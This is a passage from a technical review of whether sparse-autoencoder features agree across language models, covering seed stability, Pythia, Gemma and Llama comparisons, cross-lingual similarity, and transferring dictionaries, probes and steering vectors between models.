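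The two dictionaries used to test the token filter also differed only in their seed, and they reached an SVCCA of 0.94. They came from a one-layer model trained on children's stories. When their latents were paired by cosine similarity, each latent had its own partner, and the average similarity was 0.9. The amount of training can't explain the gap between 0.376 and 0.94, because these dictionaries saw only about 123 million tokens (30,000 steps of 4,096). The much simpler model, its simpler text and the older type of dictionary could each have raised the score.

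Lan and colleagues compared Pythia-70m dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 latents and found that size had no clear effect on SVCCA scores, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less. The two results are compatible because the SVCCA scores leave out every latent that fails the filters.

The choice of dictionary had a larger effect. When the researchers compared their own Pythia-70m dictionaries with EleutherAI's, they found some similarity at layers 1, 3 and 5 and almost none at layers 2 and 4. They suggest the difference in training text may be responsible. But EleutherAI's dictionaries also had about 80 times as much training, used longer passages and had half as many active latents per token. The abrupt changes between layers could also be explained by SVCCA using a single axis, if it did so.

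The choice of dictionary can change which layers look alike. Layers 1 and 5 of Pythia-70m have little similarity when measured with EleutherAI's dictionaries but fairly high similarity when measured with the lightly trained ones. A map of matching layers across models may therefore depend partly on the dictionaries used.

### Dictionaries of untrained networks

Besides the ceiling, which shows how well dictionaries can agree when the models are identical, researchers need to know how much agreement they would find if the models had learned nothing. Lan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on transformers with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those of trained transformers. Most of these latents were simple, like the single-token latents that Bricken and colleagues found in their shuffled transformer. Such latents may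 come from the text itself, because each word is rare and a dictionary can pick it out even if the network does nothing useful with it.

Reconstruction quality doesn't reveal the problem either. The dictionaries for a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights explained 63 to 80% of the variance in its activations, nearly as much as those for the trained model.

When Lan and colleagues compared the two kinds of dictionary, only about 1% of the pairs survived. This is weak evidence that their method detects structure the model has learned, because few pairs survive with their lightly trained dictionaries anyway. The low similarity scores of the surviving pairs are better evidence. Scores for the untrained network were clearly lower than the 0.376 for two seeds of the trained model, which is the appropriate comparison because those dictionaries had the same small training budget.

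As in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, the control does not show how well the dictionaries of two untrained networks would match each other. The copy also kept the trained token embeddings, so its activity still contained what Pythia had learned about individual tokens, and a fully random network might match even less.

### More data and different text

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much data a dictionary needs before its latents stabilize. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to compare each with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, the fraction of shared latents rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for one TopK variant, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for the older type of dictionary. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25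 million vectors, so a dictionary can pass the usual quality checks long before its individual latents are reproducible.

These figures may be higher than they would be for dictionaries trained from different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. That would almost never happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the dictionaries probably started from the same weights. The results show how much a dictionary changes as it is trained on more data, but they don't show that dictionaries from different seeds would converge.

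*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposed that dictionaries disagree because their training text is unfamiliar to the model. Each model therefore generated the text used to train its dictionaries, starting from only the beginning-of-document token. For Pythia-2.8B, dictionaries from two seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on this text, 22% on two collections of instructions and answers, and 13% on a third. Self-generated text had no such advantage over ordinary web text, as the table shows.

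| Model | Latents | Active per token | Shared, the Pile | Shared, FineWeb (web pages) | Shared, model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | 48 | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14,336 | 48 | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18,432 | 64 | 39% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18,432 | 64 | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 80 | 11% | 9% | 9% |

Agreement varies far more between rows than between columns, so the choice among these texts matters less than the model and the settings of its dictionary. The lower agreement for larger models can't be attributed to size alone, because those models also had more active latents per token, which lowers agreement by itself. Cho and colleagues also used a learning rate for the 8-billion-parameter model that was less than a third of the rate for GPT-2 Small, and they trained every dictionary on only 100 to 150 million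 tokens. The dictionaries of the larger models may therefore not have moved far enough from their random starting points.

The contrast with Paulo and Belrose's 30% for a Llama model of the same size supports this explanation. Their dictionaries had eight times as many latents, which should have lowered agreement, and their criterion was stricter than that of Cho and colleagues, who matched only decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a looser and a stricter count for each pair of dictionaries, which makes comparisons between studies easier.

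### Different latents in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can disagree on every latent and still represent the same information. For example, suppose one dictionary covers the circle of months with three latents, centred on January, May and September, and another uses March, July and November. Each latent is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and none counts as shared, even though both sets span the same plane.

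Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether something similar happens in real dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none, with few in between. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

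Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing them also harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even though the researchers removed four times as many, which more than made up for the difference in how often they fire. Automatic descriptions mention pieces of words more often for unstable latents (39%, against 11% for stable ones) and phrases more often for stable latents (32%, against 4% for unstable ones).

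This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that simple latents match best. The two results are partly compatible, because many of the stable latents respond to single words, while the unstable ones respond to fragments and punctuation. The studies also used different measures. Two latents for a broad theme may have similar directions but fire at different strengths on many tokens, which lowers their activation correlation.

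Although the unstable latents don't reappear individually, they lie in similar regions of the activity space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of one dictionary's unstable latents captured the unstable latents of another dictionary almost as well as that dictionary's own axes did. They conclude that the seed mostly determines how a dictionary divides up a region that all the dictionaries cover.

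Agreeing on a subspace is a much weaker form of agreement than sharing latents. The unstable latents have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they use) of about 60% of the dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream. A subspace that large contains, on average, 60% of a random vector's squared length, so part of the overlap would occur by chance. Two dictionaries that agree on such a subspace may still disagree on almost all the individual features a person would want to label.

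### One common set of features or none

Paulo and Belrose conclude that there is no universal list of features, and they regard a dictionary as one of many useful ways to divide up the activity space. The training loss has many local optima, and the seed determines which one a dictionary reaches. They also argue that dictionaries would converge as they grew if they were approaching a complete list, but they diverge instead. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, a study by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) gives a geometric reason to expect dictionaries to disagree, because a concept that occupies several dimensions, like the months above, can have several equally valid sets of latents.

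Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that a model builds every representation from a fixed set of directions, with at most *K* active at once, and prove that such a set is close to unique. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every text exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* directions. The proof requires that every combination of features occurs and that their strengths vary freely. Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes doesn't meet these conditions if a square is either blue or not blue, so the theorem doesn't rule out the combined latents they described.

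A real dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, so Peng and colleagues also prove a result about which features it finds. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature *i* is active, with the features in order from most to least common. A well-trained dictionary of *m* latents recovers feature *i* if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where *C* is a constant. In other words, a feature must be common compared with all the features beyond the *m*-th put together. As the dictionary grows, that sum shrinks and rarer features qualify.

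One study compared dictionaries of the same model, using two models that each turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of size 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents. Principal components, the main axes of variation in the data, shared at most 15%, so similar text alone doesn't account for the agreement.

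These results are compatible with the low agreement between large dictionaries. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is fewer than 3,000, or about 2% of the largest dictionary, and the test gives little evidence about the other 98%. The theory also allows agreement to fall with size. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number that a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its size, *m*. Making the dictionary four times as large then doubles the guaranteed number but halves the guaranteed share. Peng and colleagues find in simulations that dictionaries recover many more features than the guaranteed number, so real shares may fall more slowly. Still, the falling percentages that Paulo and Belrose report can't by themselves rule out a common set of features.

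Researchers can test the two views by pooling dictionaries from many seeds. If there is a common set, the number of distinct latents in the pool should eventually stop growing, although this could take many seeds if most features are rare. If the latents are arbitrary divisions of a large subspace, each new seed should keep adding new ones. In Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries, the share of latents without any counterpart fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that at least some latents are arbitrary divisions, but nine seeds are too few to extrapolate with confidence.

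If a common set exists, better dictionaries and more seeds should turn up missing partners between models, provided that both models have the feature. If there is no such set, many latents would have no fixed partner even in a second copy of the same model, and researchers would have to compare subspaces instead. Each could be true of different latents. The experiments on GPT-2 suggest that some latents are stable and can be matched one by one, while the rest are less stable and only their subspace is reproducible.

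A cross-model test could begin by training several dictionaries for each model and recording how often each latent reappears. If a latent that appears in only a few of one model's dictionaries has no match in the other model, the dictionary may be the reason. A latent that reappears in nearly every dictionary of one model and in none of the other's would be much better evidence of a feature that only one model has.

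## Models trained on different data

The Pythia models, Mamba-130M and the two one-layer transformers were all trained on the Pile, so the features that recur among them could depend on that dataset. Lan and colleagues also compared models whose training differs more: base models with their fine-tuned versions, and successive generations of models from Google and Meta. Other researchers have started to compare models that were each trained on a single language and have almost no training text in common. Most of these pairs differ in more than their training text, so the effect of the text is hard to isolate.

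### A base model and its instruct version

Developers make an instruct model by training a base model further on instructions and good answers. The instruct model keeps the base model's architecture and tokenizer and starts from its weights, so the two models share most of their training.

Lan and colleagues compared layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B, a small model from Google's first Gemma generation, with the same layer of its instruct version, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents each. The SVCCA score was 0.84 and the RSA score 0.25, against 0.008 and 0.0004 for random pairings. About half of the pairs passed the filters, compared with a typical 20% in the main experiments. The dictionaries were probably well matched too, because the maker of a public dictionary for the instruct model calls it a follow-up to their own dictionaries for the base model on Hugging Face's *Gemma 2b* page.

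An RSA of 0.25 is low for two models this closely related, only slightly above the 0.195 that the same method gave for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the simple model of RSA described earlier, the shared part of the cosines is 0.58 times the size of the specific part, compared with 0.49 for the Gemma pair. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have rearranged most of the model's features, so much of the specific part probably comes from the dictionaries. An RSA near 0.2 between two other models is therefore weak evidence that their geometry differs. Training a second dictionary on the base model would test whether the dictionaries are responsible. If the two base-model dictionaries also had an RSA of about 0.25, the score would not be evidence that fine-tuning had any effect.

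The second comparison used layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B and its instruct version. The base model appears as Gemma-2-2B in the text of one appendix, but as Gemma-2-9B in the paper's list of models and the figure caption. It must be Gemma-2-9B, because Gemma-2-2B has only 26 layers.

On average, 22% of the pairs were kept, ranging from 16 to 34%. SVCCA was higher for layers closer together, and RSA was low except between corresponding layers. Six of the nine combinations match layers at different depths, which may help explain why the average is lower than the 50% for the first-generation pair.

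Paulo and Belrose reported that Google used a single random seed for its Gemma 2 dictionaries. The shared seed may have raised the scores for this pair, because the two 9B models have vectors of the same length and their dictionaries could have started from identical directions.

Because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, the two models' axes should still largely correspond. Instead of using SVCCA, researchers could compare the latents by cosine similarity and count how many have a close match. A fair count would require dictionaries trained with different seeds.

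### Two generations of Gemma

Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B have the same tokenizer and similar sizes, so Lan and colleagues could pair the models' latents token by token. Apart from layer 0, nearly every pair of layers scored higher than at least 99% of random pairings on both measures. Middle layers again matched best. The last layer of Gemma-1-2B was most similar to late layers of Gemma-2-2B. Early layers of Gemma-2-2B, such as layer 2, had very low similarity to any layer of Gemma-1-2B.

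The researchers also compared latents for single topics, using the same keyword method as for Pythia. The table shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, alongside the earlier Pythia scores.

| Topic | Gemma pairs | Gemma SVCCA | Average after shuffling | *p*-value | Pythia SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and roles | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Emotions | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
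| Calendar | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Time | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Nature | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Countries are the only topic that fails the test, but with only 21 pairs, the result doesn't show that the two generations arrange countries differently. The shuffled averages are again consistent with an SVCCA that uses a single axis. If so, a score of 0.39 over 21 pairs is compatible with any true value from about zero to 0.70. The same score over 32 pairs, the number in the Pythia comparison, would have passed.

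Five of the six topics score lower for the Gemma pair than for the Pythia pair, whose models were trained on the same text. Under the single-axis assumption, no single difference is significant, but together they suggest a modest decline. Different training text could cause such a decline, but so could several other changes between the two Gemma generations.

Google's descriptions of the training text are too vague to show how many documents the two generations share. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) quotes Google's description of the first generation's data as mainly English web documents, mathematics and code. For the second generation, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) lists mainly English web documents, code and scientific articles. *Data Mixture Inference* also estimates what text a tokenizer was built from, but that method can't distinguish between the generations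 because they use the same tokenizer.

Google also changed the training method, using distillation for Gemma-2-2B, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's next-token probabilities. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Gemma-2-2B used 2 trillion training tokens, compared with 3 trillion for the older model, and still performed significantly better. The number of layers rose from 18 to 26, and the residual stream grew from 2,048 to 2,304 dimensions. Gemma 2 also alternates layers that attend to at most 4,096 tokens with layers that attend to up to 8,192. The test passages were at most 150 tokens long, so the 4,096-token limit had no direct effect on the comparison, but it may have affected what the layers learned.

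The dictionaries probably had different makers too. Google's collection covers only Gemma 2, so the Gemma 1 dictionaries must have come from elsewhere, most likely from *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs* on Hugging Face. Their maker warns that nobody has studied them extensively.

Distillation also affects how to interpret the comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* states that both learned from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. If so, their common teacher could make their features more alike than those of independently trained models.

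For Gemma 3, Google added images and more multilingual text to the training data and adopted a new tokenizer with 262,000 entries, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Comparing Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 would therefore require a way to pair latents when the two models split the same text into different tokens.

### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1-8B at layer 25 of 32, using 10,000 tokens. SVCCA was 0.3, and only 7% of Llama 3.1's latent pairs remained after filtering. The paired latents had an average activation correlation of 0.66, so they fire on much the same text even though they are arranged differently in the two models.

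Meta changed the training data between Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 8B, released that July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the later model as multilingual and built for long texts, and the earlier one as neither. But the comparison is also between an instruct model and a base model, which is easy to miss because an appendix drops "Instruct" from the name.

The dictionaries differ even more. The one for Llama 3 has 65,536 latents and the one for Llama 3.1 has 32,768, and they use different activation functions. The smaller one probably comes from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a collection trained on the Llama 3.1 base model. The researchers had little choice, because the library they used offered only one dictionary for Llama 3 at the time.

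The short test text may also have reduced the number of survivors. With 10,000 tokens, many latents fire only a few times, so two partners are less likely to share one of their five strongest tokens. Lan and colleagues point out that a score of 0.3 is ordinary for late layers. The result does not estimate the effect of Meta's new data.

### Pairing latents across languages

Models trained on different languages differ more clearly in their training text, but their latents never fire on the same tokens, so an English latent for "rain" and a German one for "Regen" can be compared only through translation. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes making such comparisons with Goldfish, a family of small models for 350 languages, each trained on text in one language.

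The researchers would train a dictionary at every layer of each model, then run translations of the same sentences through the models. Each latent would get one activation value per sentence, so each model's table would have a row for every sentence instead of every token, and the rows would correspond across languages. They would then calculate Pearson correlations between the models' latents, match the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm and average the correlations of the matched pairs.

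Comparing latents over whole sentences loses detail. An English latent for "thunder" and a German one for "Blitz" (lightning) would correlate strongly if the two words usually occurred in the same sentences. Aligning individual words would distinguish the two latents, as long as the alignment was accurate. Word alignment could also help pair latents of two English models with different tokenizers.

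Unrelated latents can also match by chance. With 1,000 sentences and 10,000 latents per model, the best match for an unrelated latent would have a correlation of about 0.12, or higher if the latents are rarely active. Zhou and Salhan plan three baselines, but only shuffling the sentences measures these chance correlations. Shuffling the order of the latents before matching changes nothing, because the algorithm would find the same pairs. Matching a model with a reordered copy of itself gives a perfect score and checks only that the algorithm works.

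The paper is a three-page plan with no results. It predicts that latents for punctuation, numerals and delimiters will recur in every language. Lan and colleagues' filter would remove many of these latents.

### What monolingual models share

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), the full study that followed, compares the models' whole internal activity instead of their latents. It covers nine languages and 36 pairs of Goldfish models with 125 million parameters each. The researchers found at most 0.1% English in samples of the training text for the eight other languages.

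They scored similarity with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let **X** and **Y** hold one vector per sentence from each model, with the average vector subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert}$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if a rotation and a uniform change of scale turn one arrangement of sentences into the other.

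In the last layer, translated sentences scored 0.78 on average and shuffled sentences 0.17. For individually aligned words, the corresponding scores were 0.38 and 0.03. The word score of 0.38 is probably the better guide to sparse dictionaries, since many latents respond to single words. Similarity also rose with the amount of training text, from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per model. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes had 39 million parameters, a different size from those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes, so only comparisons within each pair show the effect of more text alone.

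Similarity also varies with the languages compared. English and German scored 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic 0.64. Across the 36 pairs, similarity tended to be lower when the languages differed more in syntax (rank correlation −0.64). These pairs come from only nine models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

Five larger models from separate groups, each with about 1 billion parameters, help compare the effects of language and architecture. English Pythia scored 0.70 with a Chinese model of the same architecture, but 0.84 with a Portuguese model and 0.82 with an Italian one, both of other architectures. Sharing an architecture evidently didn't make up for the greater distance between English and Chinese.

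Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation to turn one Goldfish model's sentence vectors into another's. The vector nearest to a rotated one was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. But for the four language pairs they examined at layer 8, the error left after rotation had 62 to 86% of the squared length of the target vectors. Most of this error lay outside the target's main axes, where a dictionary might find rarer features. The rotation therefore shows that the models share broad structure, but their individual latents could still differ.

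The researchers also tested whether the rotated vectors affect predictions. They took the English model's vector for one country, rotated it and inserted it into the German model in place of another country's vector. In 85% of cases, this made the German model more likely to answer with the first country's capital. The rate was 98% with the German model's own vectors and about 50% with random vectors. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but its measure counts any rise in the capital's probability.

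Part of the rise might not depend on which country was inserted. Replacing France with any other country should make Paris less likely and leave more probability for every other capital. Inserting a third country's vector would measure this effect, which random vectors probably don't capture.

These results make it unlikely that models need to be trained on the same documents to be broadly similar, but they don't establish that the models share sparse features. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) finds latents that work across languages, but in models that were each trained on several languages.

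### Separating data from everything else

In the dictionary comparisons, the SVCCA score falls from 0.84 for a base model and its instruct version to 0.3 for the two Llama generations. None of this decline can confidently be attributed to training data, because the choice of layer alone can halve the score, as it did when Son and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B.

A cleaner test would use six small models with the same architecture and tokenizer but different random seeds. Three would train on one collection of text and three on another of equal size, giving six pairs of models trained on the same text and nine pairs trained on different text. The dictionaries would need the same settings and the same training text, drawn equally from both collections, so that features were no harder to find in one model than in another. Subtracting the average score for different-text pairs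 from the average for same-text pairs would estimate the effect of data, much as Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of architecture.

The result would depend on how the collections differ. Training on two random halves of the Pile would show whether models need the same documents to learn the same features, while training on web pages and scientific papers would show the effect of different kinds of text. Researchers could also remove one subject, such as DNA sequences, from a single collection. If the three models trained on that collection then lacked the DNA latent, but their other latents still had matches in the other models, the experiment would tie the DNA feature directly to the DNA sequences in the training data.

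## Moving a dictionary from one model into another

The comparisons so far pair latents from separately trained dictionaries, so their scores mix differences between the models with differences between the dictionaries. Transfer needs only one dictionary. Researchers train it on one model, apply it to the activity of another, and check whether it still reconstructs that activity. They can also move a single probe or steering vector. Nobody has to match latents, because each one keeps its number and label. Transfer can also test what a feature does. Two latents for Arabic script can correlate just because both models read the same text, but a steering vector for Arabic works only if it makes the second model write Arabic.

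### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

The simplest case is a base model and its fine-tuned version. Their activity vectors have the same length, and their axes may still correspond, so researchers can apply the base model's dictionary unchanged. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this for three models in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They replaced the chat model's activity at a middle layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured the next-token loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

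For Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself. The chat model's loss was 1.70 without a dictionary, 1.78 with its own dictionary and 1.80 with the base model's. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results, but on Gemma-1-2B the loss rose from 3.13 to 10.12. These figures exclude tokens with unusually large activity, which the transferred dictionaries reconstructed very badly. Fewer than 1% of tokens were excluded, and most of them were markers for the start of a document.

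*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project for an AI safety course, tested two models fine-tuned for narrower purposes. One was a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics, and the other was the instruct version of Gemma-1-2B after further training on Python code. The table shows how the base dictionaries performed on 256,000 tokens.

| | Mistral-7B | Mathematics version | Gemma-1-2B | Python version |
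|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Explained variance | 68% | 58% | 97% | −1,027% |
| Loss added by the reconstruction | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Latents that never fired | 0.8% | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

An explained variance of −1,027% means that the squared error is about eleven times what it would be if you guessed the average vector every time. Kissane and colleagues had already seen the dictionary fail on the instruct model, so training on Python isn't the main cause. They attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the base and instruct weights. The activity also differed more between the two Gemma models, where vectors for the same token had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.96 for the two Mistral models.

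The researchers on the course project also correlated each latent's activations in the base model with its activations in the fine-tuned model. In a sample of up to 1,000 latents, the average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, although about a tenth of the Gemma latents were above 0.8. A dictionary that fails as a whole may therefore still contain some usable latents. The test used the dictionaries' original training text, so it doesn't show how well they work on the code and mathematics that the fine-tuned models learned.

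The failure on Gemma contrasts with the SVCCA of 0.84 that Lan and colleagues found between separate dictionaries for its base and instruct versions. Both results can be right, because SVCCA allows for a linear transformation and direct reuse does not. Fine-tuning might have moved the features without greatly changing how they are arranged, but none of these studies tested this by fitting a map between the two Gemma models.

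A little retraining can also repair a dictionary. After Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million more tokens from the chat model, it performed about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million, even on the tokens with unusually large activity. They didn't check whether the latents kept their meanings.

### Rotating one model into another

There is no reason for models trained from different seeds to share axes, so a dictionary should fail when moved unchanged from one to another. *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), a post by an independent researcher, confirms this with nine Pythia-70m models. Dictionaries from one model had negative explained variance on the others at every layer from the second block onward. The researcher then fitted the rotation that best aligned each model's activity with the first model's. After this rotation, the same dictionaries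 explained 85 to 99% of the variance without retraining.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the post also reports an explained variance of 94 to 98% for random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activity. A dictionary can therefore score this high on data with no sparse features, and the rotation may only have lined up the main axes of variation. It is also puzzling that the fitted rotations look completely random, yet the directions in the two models' dictionaries have cosine similarities around 0.9 before any rotation. One possible explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same weights and moved little during training.

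### Stitching maps between models of different widths

A rotation can't connect models whose vectors have different lengths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used stitching maps, each of which is a matrix plus an offset. For a small model A and a large model B, they fitted one map in each direction:

$$T_\uparrow(\mathbf{x}_A) = P_\uparrow \mathbf{x}_A + \mathbf{b}_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(\mathbf{x}_B) = P_\downarrow \mathbf{x}_B + \mathbf{b}_\downarrow$$

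Both models read the same 180,000 passages of web text. If $\mathbf{x}_A$ and $\mathbf{x}_B$ are their vectors at the same token, training minimises the sum of four mean squared errors:

$$\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(\mathbf{x}_A), \mathbf{x}_B) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(\mathbf{x}_B), \mathbf{x}_A) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(\mathbf{x}_A)), \mathbf{x}_A) + \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(\mathbf{x}_B)), \mathbf{x}_B)$$

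The first two terms train each map to reproduce the other model's activations, and the last two train the maps to invert each other. The researchers picked a layer in the small model and stitched it to the large model's layer with the most similar activations, as measured by SVCCA.

To use A's dictionary on B, one maps B's vector down, runs it through the dictionary, and maps the reconstruction back up. The maps are linear apart from their offsets, so these three steps collapse into a new dictionary for B. If A's encoder computes $\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e)$, where σ is the activation function, the new weights are

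$$W_e' = W_e P_\downarrow, \quad \mathbf{b}_e' = W_e \mathbf{b}_\downarrow + \mathbf{b}_e, \quad W_d' = P_\uparrow W_d, \quad \mathbf{b}_d' = P_\uparrow \mathbf{b}_d + \mathbf{b}_\uparrow$$

The matrices change the latents' directions, while the offsets affect only the biases.

Suppose A has two dimensions, B has three, all offsets are zero, and

$$P_\uparrow = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_\downarrow = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

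A latent for Arabic script in A has (0.6, 0.8) as both its encoder and its decoder direction. In B, its decoder direction becomes (0.6, 1.6, 0.6) and its encoder direction (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). If B's vector at an Arabic token is (4, 8, 2), the latent's activation is 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 5, and it adds 5 × (0.6, 1.6, 0.6) = (3, 8, 3) to the reconstruction.

The reconstruction misses the remainder, (1, 0, −1), because $P_\downarrow$ maps that direction to zero. If B used this direction to separate Arabic from Persian, no latent carried over from A could detect the difference.

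### Reconstruction in the larger model

Chen and colleagues first tested the maps without a dictionary. They ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the activity into the other model, and finished the computation there. The table gives the next-token loss.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Large to small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
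| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

They describe these losses as close to the originals and say that the smaller model limits performance. This description fits GPT-2 when activity moves from the small model to the large one, because the combined model performs like GPT-2 Small. The Pythia and Gemma combinations do worse than either model alone. For Gemma, moving activity from the smaller model to the larger one adds 0.92 to the larger model's loss, so the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of 2.5.

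The dictionaries lost much of their accuracy in the larger models, as the next table shows.

| Small and large model | Explained variance, small | Explained variance, large | Loss added, small | Loss added, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 83% | 48% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 89% | 61% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 79% | 58% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that lost dimensions partly explain the damage from transferring a dictionary. A dictionary from Gemma-2-2B can cover at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma-2-9B. But mapping activity into the small model's space and back is subject to the same limit, and in GPT-2 Medium this adds only 0.04 to the loss, compared with 0.96 for the transferred dictionary. The lost dimensions therefore explain little of the damage in GPT-2. A more likely cause is that the mapped activity contains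 information for which the small model's dictionary has no latents. In Gemma the round trip adds 0.30, so the lost dimensions may matter more there.

### The saving in training cost

A transferred dictionary can still be a good starting point for training. When Chen and colleagues continued training one on Pythia-160m, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than a dictionary with random starting weights. The reduction of one half reported in the paper's abstract is the upper end of this range. It already accounts for fitting the stitching maps, which takes about 1% as much computation as training a dictionary.

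This comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the small model's dictionary. The researchers estimate that training a dictionary of about 32,000 latents takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for Pythia-70m and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for Pythia-160m. Transferring the smaller dictionary would therefore save roughly 18 to 30% of the total for someone who wants both, but someone who wants only the larger one and doesn't already have the smaller would use more compute than by training from scratch. The researchers' rough trend lines also suggest that the advantage shrinks as the training budget grows.

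During this training, the transferred directions moved less than random starting directions. Chen and colleagues infer that the transferred directions were already near their final positions. That is plausible, but Paulo and Belrose found that starting weights largely determine which of many possible dictionaries training reaches. The transferred directions might have moved little because they were already good enough, even if training from scratch would have found others.

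### Probes and steering vectors

Probes can be transferred between models in the same way as encoders. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m for eight classification tasks, then applied them to Pythia-160m activations mapped into the smaller model's space. Probes on the full activation vector were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few of the dictionary's latents did better than random latents on most tasks, but did poorly on the programming-language and human-language tasks. Retraining them on the same latents nearly closed the gap, so the latents contained the information but the original probes weighted them incorrectly.

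To move a steering vector, the researchers multiplied it by the map's matrix and left out the offset. For each of 20 languages, they computed a vector from the average difference between a model's activity on text in that language and on English text. They then adjusted the model's activity along each vector while it answered 163 English prompts, none of which asked for another language. The table shows how often the two Gemma models answered in the target language, which they almost never did without steering.

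| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
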